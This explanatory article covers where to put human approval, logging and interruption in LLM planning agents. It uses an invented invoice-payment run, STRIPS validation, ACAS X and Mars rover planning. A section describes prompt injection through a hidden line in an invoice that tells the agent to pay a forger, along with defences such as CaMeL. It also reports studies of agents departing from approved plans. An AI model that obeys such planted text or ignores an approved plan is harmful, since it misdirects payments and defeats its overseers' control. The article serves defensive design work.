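# Where to place human approval, action logging and interruption in AI agents that plan as they work

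## What is a planning agent, and at which points can a person step in?

A planning agent is a computer program that receives a goal, works out a sequence of actions that should reach it, and carries them out. The idea comes from automated planning, a long-established branch of artificial intelligence. If the program knows its environment and can predict what each action will do, it can compute the whole plan in advance. Otherwise, it has to revise the plan as results come in. Many current agents use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, as the planner, and they act through software tools such as a database query, a shell command, a payment form, or an email account.

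Because these agents change things in the world, whoever runs one has to decide when a person should approve its actions, what to record, and how to stop it partway. The answers depend on when the agent chooses its next action, which varies considerably between agents.

### The loop, with 40 invoices

An *action* is one step by which the agent reads from or changes something outside itself, usually a call to a software tool. Actions happen within a loop. The agent receives a goal and proposes a plan, which may be a full list of steps or only the next one. It chooses an action and fills in details such as the file, account or amount. The action runs, and the agent reads the result. The agent then continues, replaces the rest of the plan if the result was unexpected, or stops if it judges that it has reached the goal.

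The model has no direct access to the bank. It writes a request to act, and the software around it, usually called the harness, runs the request or holds it back. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes approvals that take place between the request and its execution. The model can still request an action, but the harness records a pending approval instead of running the tool, saves the state of the run, and resumes from there once someone has decided.

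The following example and its figures are invented. A company has an agent pay 40 supplier invoices. For each invoice, the agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, compares the two, drafts the payment, submits it, and emails a confirmation to the supplier. The agent also changes the bank details of three suppliers in the company's register, so it takes 40 × 6 + 3 = 243 actions in total. In 160 of them, it only reads, compares or prepares a draft that it can throw away. The other 83 have outside effects, meaning that they change something beyond the agent's own working material: 40 payments, 40 emails and three changes to bank details. The payments and bank detail changes, 43 in all, are hard to undo. A second email can usually correct a mistaken one, but restoring an old account number in the register doesn't recover money already sent to the new account. Each action takes 5 seconds,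 so a run without interruptions lasts 1,215 seconds, a little over 20 minutes.

For a payment, submission is the *commit point*, the moment after which the effect is hard to undo. Before then, the company can discard anything the agent has done to the invoice without loss.

### Fixed plan, revised plan, or one action at a time

An agent with a *fixed plan* works out the complete sequence of steps before it starts and does not change it during the run. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, call this the predefined mode. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, split the work between a planner, usually a strong LLM, and an executor, which takes one step at a time and may be a smaller model or ordinary code. They also allow for an optional verifier, a person or a program that inspects the plan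 before anything runs. The plan can be a numbered list, a structured file, or a graph showing which steps depend on which. It may contain branches, such as "if the comparison fails, skip this invoice", as long as the planner wrote them beforehand. It may also leave values to be filled in later, so "pay the amount on the invoice" is a fixed step even when the amount is still unknown.

Both of the other arrangements involve *online planning*, in which the agent chooses or revises its next actions during execution, based on what earlier actions returned. One starts from a full plan and allows *replanning*, which replaces the remaining part of the plan. Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025), in *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, built such an agent to help engineers find out why chips fail. Its planner drafts a list of steps, an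 executor carries out one, and a replanner then revises the rest. This repeats until the plan is complete or the agent reaches a limit of 15 steps. The replanner may change only future steps. Dobrovsky and colleagues enforced this rule through the model's prompt, and they count doing so among their main difficulties. If the record of what an agent has done matters to a supervisor, that record should not depend on whether a model follows its prompt.

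The same team also built a version with no full plan, following the ReAct pattern (short for reasoning and acting), which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). A ReAct agent writes a thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation, and then repeats the cycle. At step $t$, the agent chooses its next move based on the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, which contains its observations and actions so far. ReAct enlarges the set of possible moves from the actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A move in $L$ is a thought, which extends the context to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \text{thought})$ but doesn't affect the environment. Any plan the agent has is therefore in its thoughts, and any later thought can change it. A supervisor can read the thoughts, and Yao and colleagues propose that a person could even edit them to redirect the agent mid-run, but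 there is no complete plan to approve at the start. The reason ReAct performs well is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance to the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action.

Real systems mix these approaches. Del Rosario and colleagues point out that the executor of a fixed plan can itself be a ReAct agent that works out each step for itself. A person who approves the line "pay invoice 17" in such a system has not approved the six actions needed to carry it out, because the agent has not chosen them yet. Oota and colleagues distinguish a plan that the harness enforces from one that a ReAct agent only receives as context. The second is closer to advice, since being in the prompt does not make a plan binding. They also describe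 a mode in which an orchestrating agent splits the task among workers, and another in which the agent runs several candidate plans to the end and keeps the best result. The latter suits a simulator better than a system where actions have real effects, such as a bank account.

### What approval, logging and interruption can each do

An *approval gate* is a point where execution cannot continue until a person or an automated check approves. Because the decision comes before the action runs, a gate can prevent the action's effects. *Plan approval* is a single decision on a whole proposed plan before its first action, and *action approval* is a decision on one action just before it runs. At an *automated gate*, software such as a rule set or a classifier decides instead of a person.

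*SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a personal-assistant agent of that name, describes how action approval works. The harness halts at the tool call and sends the user the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call. The user can approve, deny or modify the request. After a denial, the agent gets a message it can reason about, so the denial blocks only that call and the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. An approval can also cover more than one call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an option that stores an approval for a given tool and applies it for the rest of the run, so someone who used it on the first payment would not be asked about the other 39.

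An *action log* is a time-ordered record of plans, approvals, actions and results, kept where the agent cannot alter it. It lets people reconstruct what happened, such as which payments the agent made, to which accounts, and who approved them, but it does not prevent any action by itself. The chip-failure agent keeps a technical record of system events and errors, and a separate record for users of each step's findings and references.

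*Interruption* means pausing, cancelling or shutting down an agent while it is working. It limits the damage to what has already happened. Suppose the invoice agent is processing 40 invoices one at a time and someone stops it after the twentieth. Twenty payments have already gone out, and the person who stopped it has to check the log or ask the bank to find out which ones.

### The points where a person can step in

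| Point | What there is to look at in the invoice run | What a refusal or a stop can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The instruction to pay 40 invoices and change three bank details | All 243 actions |
| The plan | The steps, their order and the tools, often with amounts still blank | Every action in the plan |
| Before an action | One supplier, one amount, one account | That action |
| During an action | A submission in progress | Any part that has not yet taken effect |
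| After an action | The bank's reply | Later actions only |
| At replanning | The old remaining steps beside the new ones | The new steps |
| At a handover to a second agent | The task and the access that go with it | Everything the second agent would do |

A control on the goal may be automatic. For example, OpenAI's input guardrails can check the user's request before the main model starts. The agent may also have a question, such as "which of the two suppliers with this name?" *SemaClaw* rightly separates such questions from permission requests, because answering them gives the agent information without authorising any action.

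Some products already ask the user to approve a plan. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, a coding agent explores the existing code and drafts a plan for the user to approve before it edits anything. Approval of a single action is still more common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 could pause at run time for a person's decision, mostly about one command or tool call. Some asked instead about a set of file changes or a request for wider permissions. Devin, a coding agent, asks twice, first about the plan and again when the finished code is ready for review.

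Systems also differ in what triggers a pause. Wang and colleagues list systems that ask about every action, systems that ask only when an action would leave a sandbox (a closed-off working area), and others that respond to a list of dangerous patterns, an estimate of risk, or the agent's own low confidence. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes more broadly between checkpoints that designers specify beforehand and reviews that arise during the run. An uncertain agent can request a review, and the orchestrator, the component that directs the agents, decides whether to pass the request to a person. The orchestrator can also start a review itself, for example because of unusual behaviour or mounting cost. Operators can add their own controls. Anthropic lets users of its coding agent, Claude Code, attach scripts called hooks to set moments in a session, including when a prompt is submitted,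 just before and after a tool call, and when a subagent starts or finishes its work.

An agent that submits its 40 payments one by one is far easier to stop once it has started than one that submits them together. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a cancel command skips any tools that have not started if the tools run in sequence. If they run concurrently, all of them have already launched, and each has to check for the cancel signal itself.

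After the action, a reviewer can inspect the result before the agent goes on, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls post-execution review. At this point, the reviewer can stop a payment only if the agent has drafted it but not yet submitted it. Automated checks have the same limit. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes checks that run after a tool has finished and can replace its output with a rejection message. If the tool has submitted a payment, such a check can keep the agent from reading the bank's reply, but the money has already left.

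Replanning and handover are easy to overlook because neither has an outside effect of its own. Replanning may remove steps that someone approved earlier, and it is hard to decide whether the approval extends to their replacements. Handover can leave some agents unchecked. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the invoice agent passed the three bank changes to a second agent, then took the work back to write the closing report, neither guardrail would run for the second agent. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect. Approval requests that arise inside a nested agent do appear in the outer run, where the person is, and the delegation itself can require approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns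 the duty of maintaining coherent oversight along the whole chain to whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents.

### Gates that wait and reviews that run alongside

A gate that waits holds the action until a person or a classifier approves or rejects it. A classifier may take a second, but a manager may take a whole weekend, which is why OpenAI's toolkit can store a paused run and reload it later. The gate also needs a rule for what to do if no decision arrives. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that the system refuse the action when the review times out.

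A parallel review starts at the same time as the work it checks, and the agent keeps working during the review. OpenAI's input guardrails run this way by default to save time, but according to its documentation, the agent may already have run tools by the time the check finds a problem. People also review in parallel. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes approval checkpoints "in the loop" from monitoring "on the loop", where a person watches and can step in, and from reviewing actions in batches. If each action takes 5 seconds, a person who needs a minute to notice a wrong payment will be 12 actions behind, and the agent could have paid two more invoices by then.

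A parallel review can still prevent an effect if it finishes before the commit point. For example, a review of the comparison between invoice and purchase order can run while the agent drafts the payment. The agent then has to wait only at submission, and only if the review is unfinished.

### Early checks and late checks

These controls are hard to place because a decision that covers more actions is made with less information. A manager who approves the invoice plan before the run decides once for all 243 actions, but sees only a template of six steps and the names of three suppliers, with no amounts and no sign that an invoice fails to match its order. A manager who approves each payment at submission sees the supplier, the amount, the account and the result of comparing the invoice with its order, but has to decide 40 times.

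Asking for approval late does not guarantee that the person sees this information, though. Wang and colleagues found that some prompts show the user little more than a request to allow the action, while the most detailed displays accompany plans and file changes. A person who checks a single action late can also miss problems that are visible only across several actions. Two invoices for the same delivery can each look correct alone, and a payment can match its purchase order while going to an account number that the agent changed ten minutes earlier.

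The agent can read all 40 invoices, find the orders and compare them before it proposes anything. This takes 120 actions and ten minutes but changes nothing outside the agent, and the manager then approves the remaining 123 actions with the amounts filled in. However, the agent then reads documents written by outsiders before it has made its plan. An invoice can carry *prompt injection*, text planted to make the agent follow someone else's instructions, so Del Rosario and colleagues want the plan settled before the agent reads any such material.

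## What can be checked when the whole plan is fixed in advance?

If an agent settles its plan before it acts, someone can step through the plan first and see whether it would work. Automated planning has had a precise way of doing this since 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson at the Stanford Research Institute developed a planner called STRIPS. In 1998, Drew McDermott and colleagues drew on its way of describing actions for PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which let different planners compete on the same problems. A PDDL problem has a domain description, which lists the possible actions and the kinds of facts they depend on, and a problem description, which lists the objects, the facts true at the start, and the goal.

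### Stepping through one invoice

In STRIPS, a *state* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. Each action $a$ has *preconditions*, $\text{pre}(a)$, which must be true before it can run. It also has *effects*: the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. The action can run in state $s$ if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it then produces the state

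$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

To validate a plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$, a checker starts from the initial state $s_0$, tests the preconditions of $a_1$, computes the next state $s_1$, and repeats this for each remaining action. The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold in the state where it would run and the final state $s_n$ contains every fact in the goal $G$.

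For one invoice in the invented payment run, the six actions could look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Invoice received | Invoice read |
| Find the purchase order | Invoice read | Order found |
| Compare the two | Invoice read, order found | Purchase order matched |
| Draft the payment | Invoice read | Payment drafted |
| Submit the payment | Payment drafted, purchase order matched | Invoice paid |
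| Email the supplier | Invoice paid | Supplier told |

Submitting also makes "payment drafted" false, because it uses up the draft. The goal is "invoice paid" and "supplier told".

Suppose the planner leaves out the comparison and proposes the other five actions in order. After the first three, the state contains "invoice received", "invoice read", "order found" and "payment drafted". The fourth action, submission, also needs "purchase order matched", which is missing. The checker therefore rejects the plan at that action and can report the missing fact before any money moves. With the comparison restored, all six actions can run and the final state contains the goal.

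This check is quick because it takes only one pass through the plan, or 243 steps for the whole run. Finding a plan is much harder. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. It is therefore reasonable to let an unreliable planner, such as a language model, propose the plan and have a simple program check it.

### What the check takes for granted

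The corrected plan passes only because the table lists a match as the sole result of a comparison. If invoice 17 charges for 12 chairs and the order was for 10, the plan still passes validation, although it's wrong in practice. Validation proves that the plan reaches the stated goal if the world behaves as the model describes.

The goal can be wrong too. "Invoice paid" is true whether the money went to the supplier or to a stranger, because the model includes no fact about who owns the account. It is also true whether the agent paid once or twice, because a set cannot contain the same fact twice. To rule out a double payment, someone has to add "invoice not yet paid" as a precondition of drafting and submitting. STRIPS allows such preconditions, but no checker will detect that one is missing.

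A company that uses this method should therefore have a person review the action descriptions and the goal carefully, and leave the order of the steps to the checker. The descriptions stay the same from one payment run to the next, so the company can reuse that review.

### How branches multiply the cases

To handle the missing chairs, the plan needs a branch after the comparison. If the invoice matches, the agent pays it, and otherwise the agent sets it aside for a person. The checker has to follow both paths, and the goal also has to change, since the agent should now pay only invoices that match.

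If the invoices don't affect each other, the checker can take them one at a time, which makes 80 short checks for 40 invoices. But if the company's bank account has a daily limit, whether the fortieth payment can go through depends on which earlier ones did, and there are $2^{40}$ combinations of outcomes, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checked a million combinations a second would need almost 13 days. With a third possible outcome for each invoice, "no purchase order found", there are $3^{40}$ combinations, or about 12 billion billion, and the same computer would need about 385,000 years.

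A checker can often avoid going through every case individually. If all 40 payments together stay under the limit, then so does any selection of them, so one addition is enough to check every case. Large systems need this kind of worst-case argument.

They need them most when the plan is a *policy*, which assigns an action to every state the system might meet, including states that no single planned path would reach. A policy computed beforehand is still a fixed plan if nothing changes it during the run.

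### ACAS X, a policy stored as a table

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for aircraft. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to change or keep the current vertical speed.

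*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) explains how the designers computed the advice in advance. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities. They attached a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to each advisory, since pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them constantly. An optimisation then scored every advisory in every stored state. In flight, the software interpolates between the stored scores around the aircraft's actual situation and uses the results, along with some extra rules, to pick the best advisory.

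The table covers 45 values for relative altitude, 25 for the vertical speed of each aircraft, 33 for the previous advisory, 101 for distance, 187 for relative speed and 37 for the angle of approach. These combine to make over 648 billion states, and a real aircraft's state nearly always falls between them.

Jeannin and colleagues did not try to prove anything about the table directly. They worked out in which situations a given advisory is safe, and proved that. Take a head-on encounter in which the advisory is to climb. A pilot who does the minimum accelerates upwards at $a_{lo}$ until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed $v_{lo}$. If its vertical speed was $v$ at the start, then after $t$ seconds it has gained a height of

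$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{lo}t^2 & \text{if } t < (v_{lo}-v)/a_{lo} \\[4pt] v_{lo}t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

Every pilot who complies will be at this height or above it. An intruder at distance $r$ and relative height $h$, with the gap closing at speed $r_v$, is therefore safe if at every moment $t$

$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \text{ ft} \quad \text{or} \quad h - h_n(t) < -100 \text{ ft}.$$

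The intruder must always be more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below. The team used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion, to prove that no near-collision occurs if each advisory meets its condition.

In an illustrative case of the condition, two aircraft fly level at the same height, and one pilot gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With an assumed acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If the gap closes at 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe only when the aircraft are at least about 4,950 feet apart. If the pilot keeps flying level for five seconds before reacting, the required distance grows by 4,000 feet.

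The team then compared the table with the proven conditions. Ten machines with 48 cores each took about eight days to check all 648 billion stored states of one development version, under 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. The team counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory broke the condition while another advisory would have met it. In the 196 billion states where no advisory was yet in force, they found about 15 billion counterexamples under each combination. Many of these were deliberate, because ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later. A looser condition that allows for one later correction left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the delay and acceleration.

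Some of the counterexamples pointed to real flaws. In one, an aircraft climbing at nearly 2,000 feet per minute would have passed clear of a descending intruder, but the table's advice was to stop climbing. A pilot who followed it at once, and got no further advice, would have had a near-collision. The ACAS X developers had found the same behaviour in simulations and were already fixing it.

The theorem is proved, but Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison with the table a thorough test, not a verification, because it gives no guarantee between stored states and assumes perfect knowledge of where both aircraft are. The theorem itself assumes that the pilot reacts within a set time and that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption of straight flight by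 treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They still had to limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since no strategy is certain to evade a more agile aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the earlier models to prove safety for a second form of the condition, still lists the pilot's reaction time among those models' assumptions.

People can break such assumptions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after air traffic control and TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, gave conflicting instructions. Checking a table in advance cannot show which instruction a pilot will follow.

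The European Union (2025) now accepts a version called ACAS Xa as an alternative to the older collision-avoidance logic, 17 years after FlightGlobal says the FAA started work. That much checking is worthwhile for a table that many aircraft will use for years, but few organisations could do anything close to it for a plan that they will run once.

### Mars rovers

Mars rover operators have to check new plans all the time. According to NASA, Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, too far to steer a rover live. For 28 years, human drivers have instead studied images and status data, sketched a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the plan to the rover. They see the result only afterwards, so they have to check the plan before sending it.

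Until recently, the daily schedule was just as rigid. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how a master sequence told the rover when to wake, heat its motors, do each activity and sleep. Because nobody could adjust the schedule once it was running, planners allowed generous margins of time and energy. A study of the Curiosity rover found that activities took 28% less time than planned on average. The schedule was easy to inspect, but the rover couldn't use the time it saved.

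Since 5 October 2023, the Perseverance rover has made its own schedule. Operators send a list of activities with constraints, such as a time window, a minimum battery charge, or the rule that photographs of a drive come after the drive. The rover's On Board Planner takes the activities in order of priority and gives each one a slot that meets the constraints. It never revises an earlier choice, which saves computing time but makes the schedule less efficient. A second program starts activities earlier or later as conditions allow, and a large deviation triggers a new schedule.

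The engineers could no longer inspect the final schedule before it ran, so they tested the software that produces it. Parjan and Gaines report 32 groups of tests covering 154 requirements, done largely in a simulator that runs six times faster than real time. The test cases included extreme and abnormal conditions, as well as plans the rover had already carried out on Mars.

Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes how the team then gave the planner control in stages. The planner first ran the rover for about half an hour, with dummy activities that moved no mechanisms. A second trial added sleep and communication windows, and a third covered a full Martian day of real work. In regular use, the planner could at first change only the timing of activities, and later their order too. By 29 January 2025 it had carried out 257 plans over 429 Martian days, and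 the scheduler had run 6,917 times, or about 27 times per plan. The team filed 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system. Far more of these were about problems caught on the ground than on the rover, and none forced a return to the old method. This is the project's own account of its work. Testing also limited how much freedom the planner got, since the team left several features switched off because they were not worth the work of testing and preparing them for use.

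In December 2025, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the Perseverance rover for NASA, had Anthropic's language model Claude plan the routes for two drives. NASA reports that the model analysed orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints. The engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

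NASA's announcement describes the route as planned without input from human route planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL engineers made minor changes when they reviewed the plan. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. The ripples mattered because the rover Spirit drove into sand in 2009 and never moved again. A simulation can only test a route against the terrain in its model, so it helps to have a reviewer who knows something the planner did not.

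On these drives, only the waypoints were fixed in advance. Perseverance's navigation system, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between them by itself. The operators therefore check the overall route on Earth and leave the details, which depend on what the rover encounters, to software they have tested separately.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

Prompt injection is another reason to fix the plan early in agents built on language models. A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it can mistake a sentence hidden in an invoice for an instruction. A ReAct agent faces this risk each time it reads a result. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the planner finishes before the first tool call, so text that arrives later can't add a step to the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, a term from conventional software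 security.

Suppose invoice 17 contains a hidden line telling the agent to make an extra payment to another account. If the software holds the agent to its plan, there are 40 payments in the list and there will be no forty-first. (Whether agents do keep to an approved plan is a separate matter.)

Fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect the data that fills its steps. If the plan is to pay the amount on each invoice into the account on that invoice, a forger can print his own account number on an invoice, and the agent will pay him without deviating from its plan or reading any hidden instructions. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent told to find a company report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website can't change the recipient or add a step, but can put a phishing message into the email.

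The protection is also weaker when a language model carries out the steps and can choose among several tools. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the model only the tools that the current step needs. An agent comparing an invoice with an order would then have no access to the payment form, even if the invoice contained instructions to use it. The agent does need that access at the payment step, where a forged account number in the invoice could still misdirect the payment.

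Checking the format of the data does little against a forged document that lists the forger's account number, because that number is valid. In a stronger design, a privileged language model makes the plan without ever seeing the raw documents, while a quarantined model reads them and returns only specific items, such as an amount and an account number. This keeps hidden instructions away from the planner, but the forger still chooses the account number.

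*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this remaining gap with a system called CaMeL. The privileged model writes the plan as a short program based on the user's request alone, and a quarantined model without tools extracts values from untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks each value's origin and checks it against a policy before every tool call. If the company's policy required account numbers to come from its own supplier register, a payment to the number on the forged invoice would fail. But somebody has to write that policy, and it can't cover everything. The amount has to come from the invoice, so an inflated amount would get through unless the comparison with the purchase order caught it.

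A plan can also be checked against an information-flow policy, a set of rules about where information may go. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a framework called ACE that checks an abstract plan this way before any step runs. This is close to STRIPS-style validation, with the rules taking the place of preconditions.

### Osprey, where operators review the whole plan

Most agents have no formal model of their actions to check a plan against, so a person has to judge the plan instead. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes a framework that lets operators do this at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. The framework generates a complete plan before it calls any tool and records which earlier outputs each step needs. In planning mode, operators see the whole plan and can approve, edit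 or reject individual steps.

In one demonstration, a user asked the system to find the range over which certain magnets had moved in the previous three days, then move them through that range and back while measuring the beam size. The plan included finding the right control variables among more than 10,000 channels, retrieving the historical data, writing a measurement script and running it. Hellert and colleagues report that the system completed the measurement, and that an expert would have needed several hours to prepare and carry it out by hand. The demonstration shows that the workflow can succeed on a working accelerator, but not how often operators notice a faulty plan.

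The system could not write the measurement script when it drew up that plan, because it first needed the range from the historical data. Osprey therefore pauses for a second approval, when a person can inspect and change the generated code before it runs. Planning mode is optional, and operators turn it on with a short command. At the Advanced Light Source, a person must explicitly approve every step that controls the machine, but analyses that only read data can run without approval.

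## What does an approval still cover when the agent changes its plan?

Like Osprey, agents that work through software tools often need data that only an earlier step can supply. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice again on Tuesday. A plan made in advance can include a step that looks up coordinates and another that uses them for a forecast, but the coordinates aren't available until the lookup returns. The paper's planner produces five steps for this request, but carrying it out takes seven calls, because Nice needs its own lookup and Tuesday needs its own date.

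Agents also plan online because conditions can change during the run. A buyer may amend a purchase order, a supplier may switch banks, or the payment service may go down for ten minutes. An agent with a fixed plan then has to stop or continue with steps that no longer fit.

Long plans are likely to need such changes. If each of $n$ steps goes as expected with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole plan runs unchanged with probability $p^n$. Suppose that each of the 40 invoices has a 98% chance of going as planned. Then

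$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45,$$

so the agent has to depart from its plan in more than half of its runs, although on average fewer than one invoice per run causes trouble. At 95% per invoice, only 13% of runs go entirely to plan. In practice, problems often come together, as when an outage holds up ten payments at once. More runs then go unchanged for the same rate of trouble per invoice.

An advance check can still cover the limits on what the planner may do and the planner itself, as it did for the Perseverance scheduler. A company could test its agent on last year's invoices and restrict the tools, accounts and sums it can use. But such a check can't establish that a particular payment is right, because the agent chooses the payment after the check.

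### How often agents keep to a declared plan

Agents also depart from their plans when nothing forces them to. Oota and colleagues measured how often this happens with three openly available models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 simulated household tasks, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204) involve websites, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems to fix.

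The agents worked under three conditions. In the first, a plain ReAct agent had no declared plan. In the second, the model wrote a plan, and the harness added it to the prompt of the same kind of agent. In the third, the model chose one of four kinds of plan, and a program built for that kind of plan controlled the order of execution.

Oota and colleagues then checked whether agents with a plan in the prompt had followed it. Their software discarded any declared step that described no action, and counted the plan as followed only if it could match every remaining step, in the declared order, to something the agent did. Extra actions in between didn't count against the agent, and neither did actions that failed. An invoice agent that made all 40 planned payments in order, plus one to a forger, would therefore pass, but an agent that skipped an unnecessary step would fail.

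The results, in per cent of runs that maintained the structure, run from the lowest to the highest of the three models:

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
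| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

The paper's abstract gives a narrower range, 22–45% across three benchmarks, which leaves out WebArena and doesn't reflect Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. The WebArena figures deserve less weight because the 66–69% given in the main text conflicts with the detailed results.

Agents followed longer plans less often, most clearly on ALFWorld, where they almost never kept to a plan of eight or more steps. Some groups of long plans contain few runs, so their exact percentages are unreliable. But the invoice run is far longer than any of these runs, with 243 actions in the environment compared with a maximum of 24. A manager who approves the invoice plan and then leaves it in the agent's prompt has little reason to expect the agent to follow it.

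These percentages depend on a rough measure. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71 of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.35. The software's kappa with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. Some of the deviations may also have been sensible. One plan listed two places to find a tomato, the fridge and the countertop, and an agent that finds it in one doesn't need the steps for the other. The study tested mid-sized open models, and the strongest commercial models may keep to their plans more often.

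If software enforces the plan, the order no longer depends on the model. The abstract reports that this raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%, but the higher figure comes from the search executor, which tries three or four plans per task and so is unsuitable for real payments. For plan approval, the fixed-plan executor is the relevant one. DeepSeek's success rates, in per cent, were:

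| Benchmark | Plan in the prompt | Fixed-plan executor | Search executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48 | 56 | 92 |
| Mind2Web | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36 | 37 | 40 |
| WebArena | 47 | 37 | 58 |

Across all three models, the fixed-plan executor matched or beat a plan in the prompt in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, though often by a small margin. Enforcing a plan therefore usually didn't lower the success rate. The main exception was DeepSeek on WebArena. However, the executor completed every step within the allowed number of actions in only 54–73% of ALFWorld tasks and 3–9% of Mind2Web tasks.

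Approvers should also be wary of plans that read well. Oota and colleagues had another language model score the ALFWorld plans before execution, and the correlation between score and success never exceeded 0.18. This may not hold for human approvers, and most plans scored well, which leaves less room for a correlation. When the models chose which kind of plan a task needed, their choices did no better than the same choices shuffled at random between tasks, so whoever runs the agent should decide whether it needs a fixed plan.

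### Planning first compared with planning while acting

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared offline and online planning on the same 50 tasks. The tasks were described in ordinary language and included delivering packages by truck and aeroplane and moving patients between hospital beds. A hidden PDDL model for each task checked whether every action's preconditions held. Offline, a system had to return a complete plan or declare the task impossible. Online, an agent acted through tools and could inspect the current state at any time. An action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the attempt.

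The best offline system solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%), and the best online agent solved 16 (40%). Every model did worse online, even though an online agent could have worked out a complete plan first and then executed it. The call limit was high enough to execute every plan that had succeeded offline. The gap therefore comes from how the agents worked, not from harder online tasks.

The agents inspected the state before only 7% of their actions, and in 58% of the attempts in which they acted at all, they never inspected it. Actions with unmet preconditions ended about two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks. The team also added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action. The critic had the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state, and it didn't improve success for any model.

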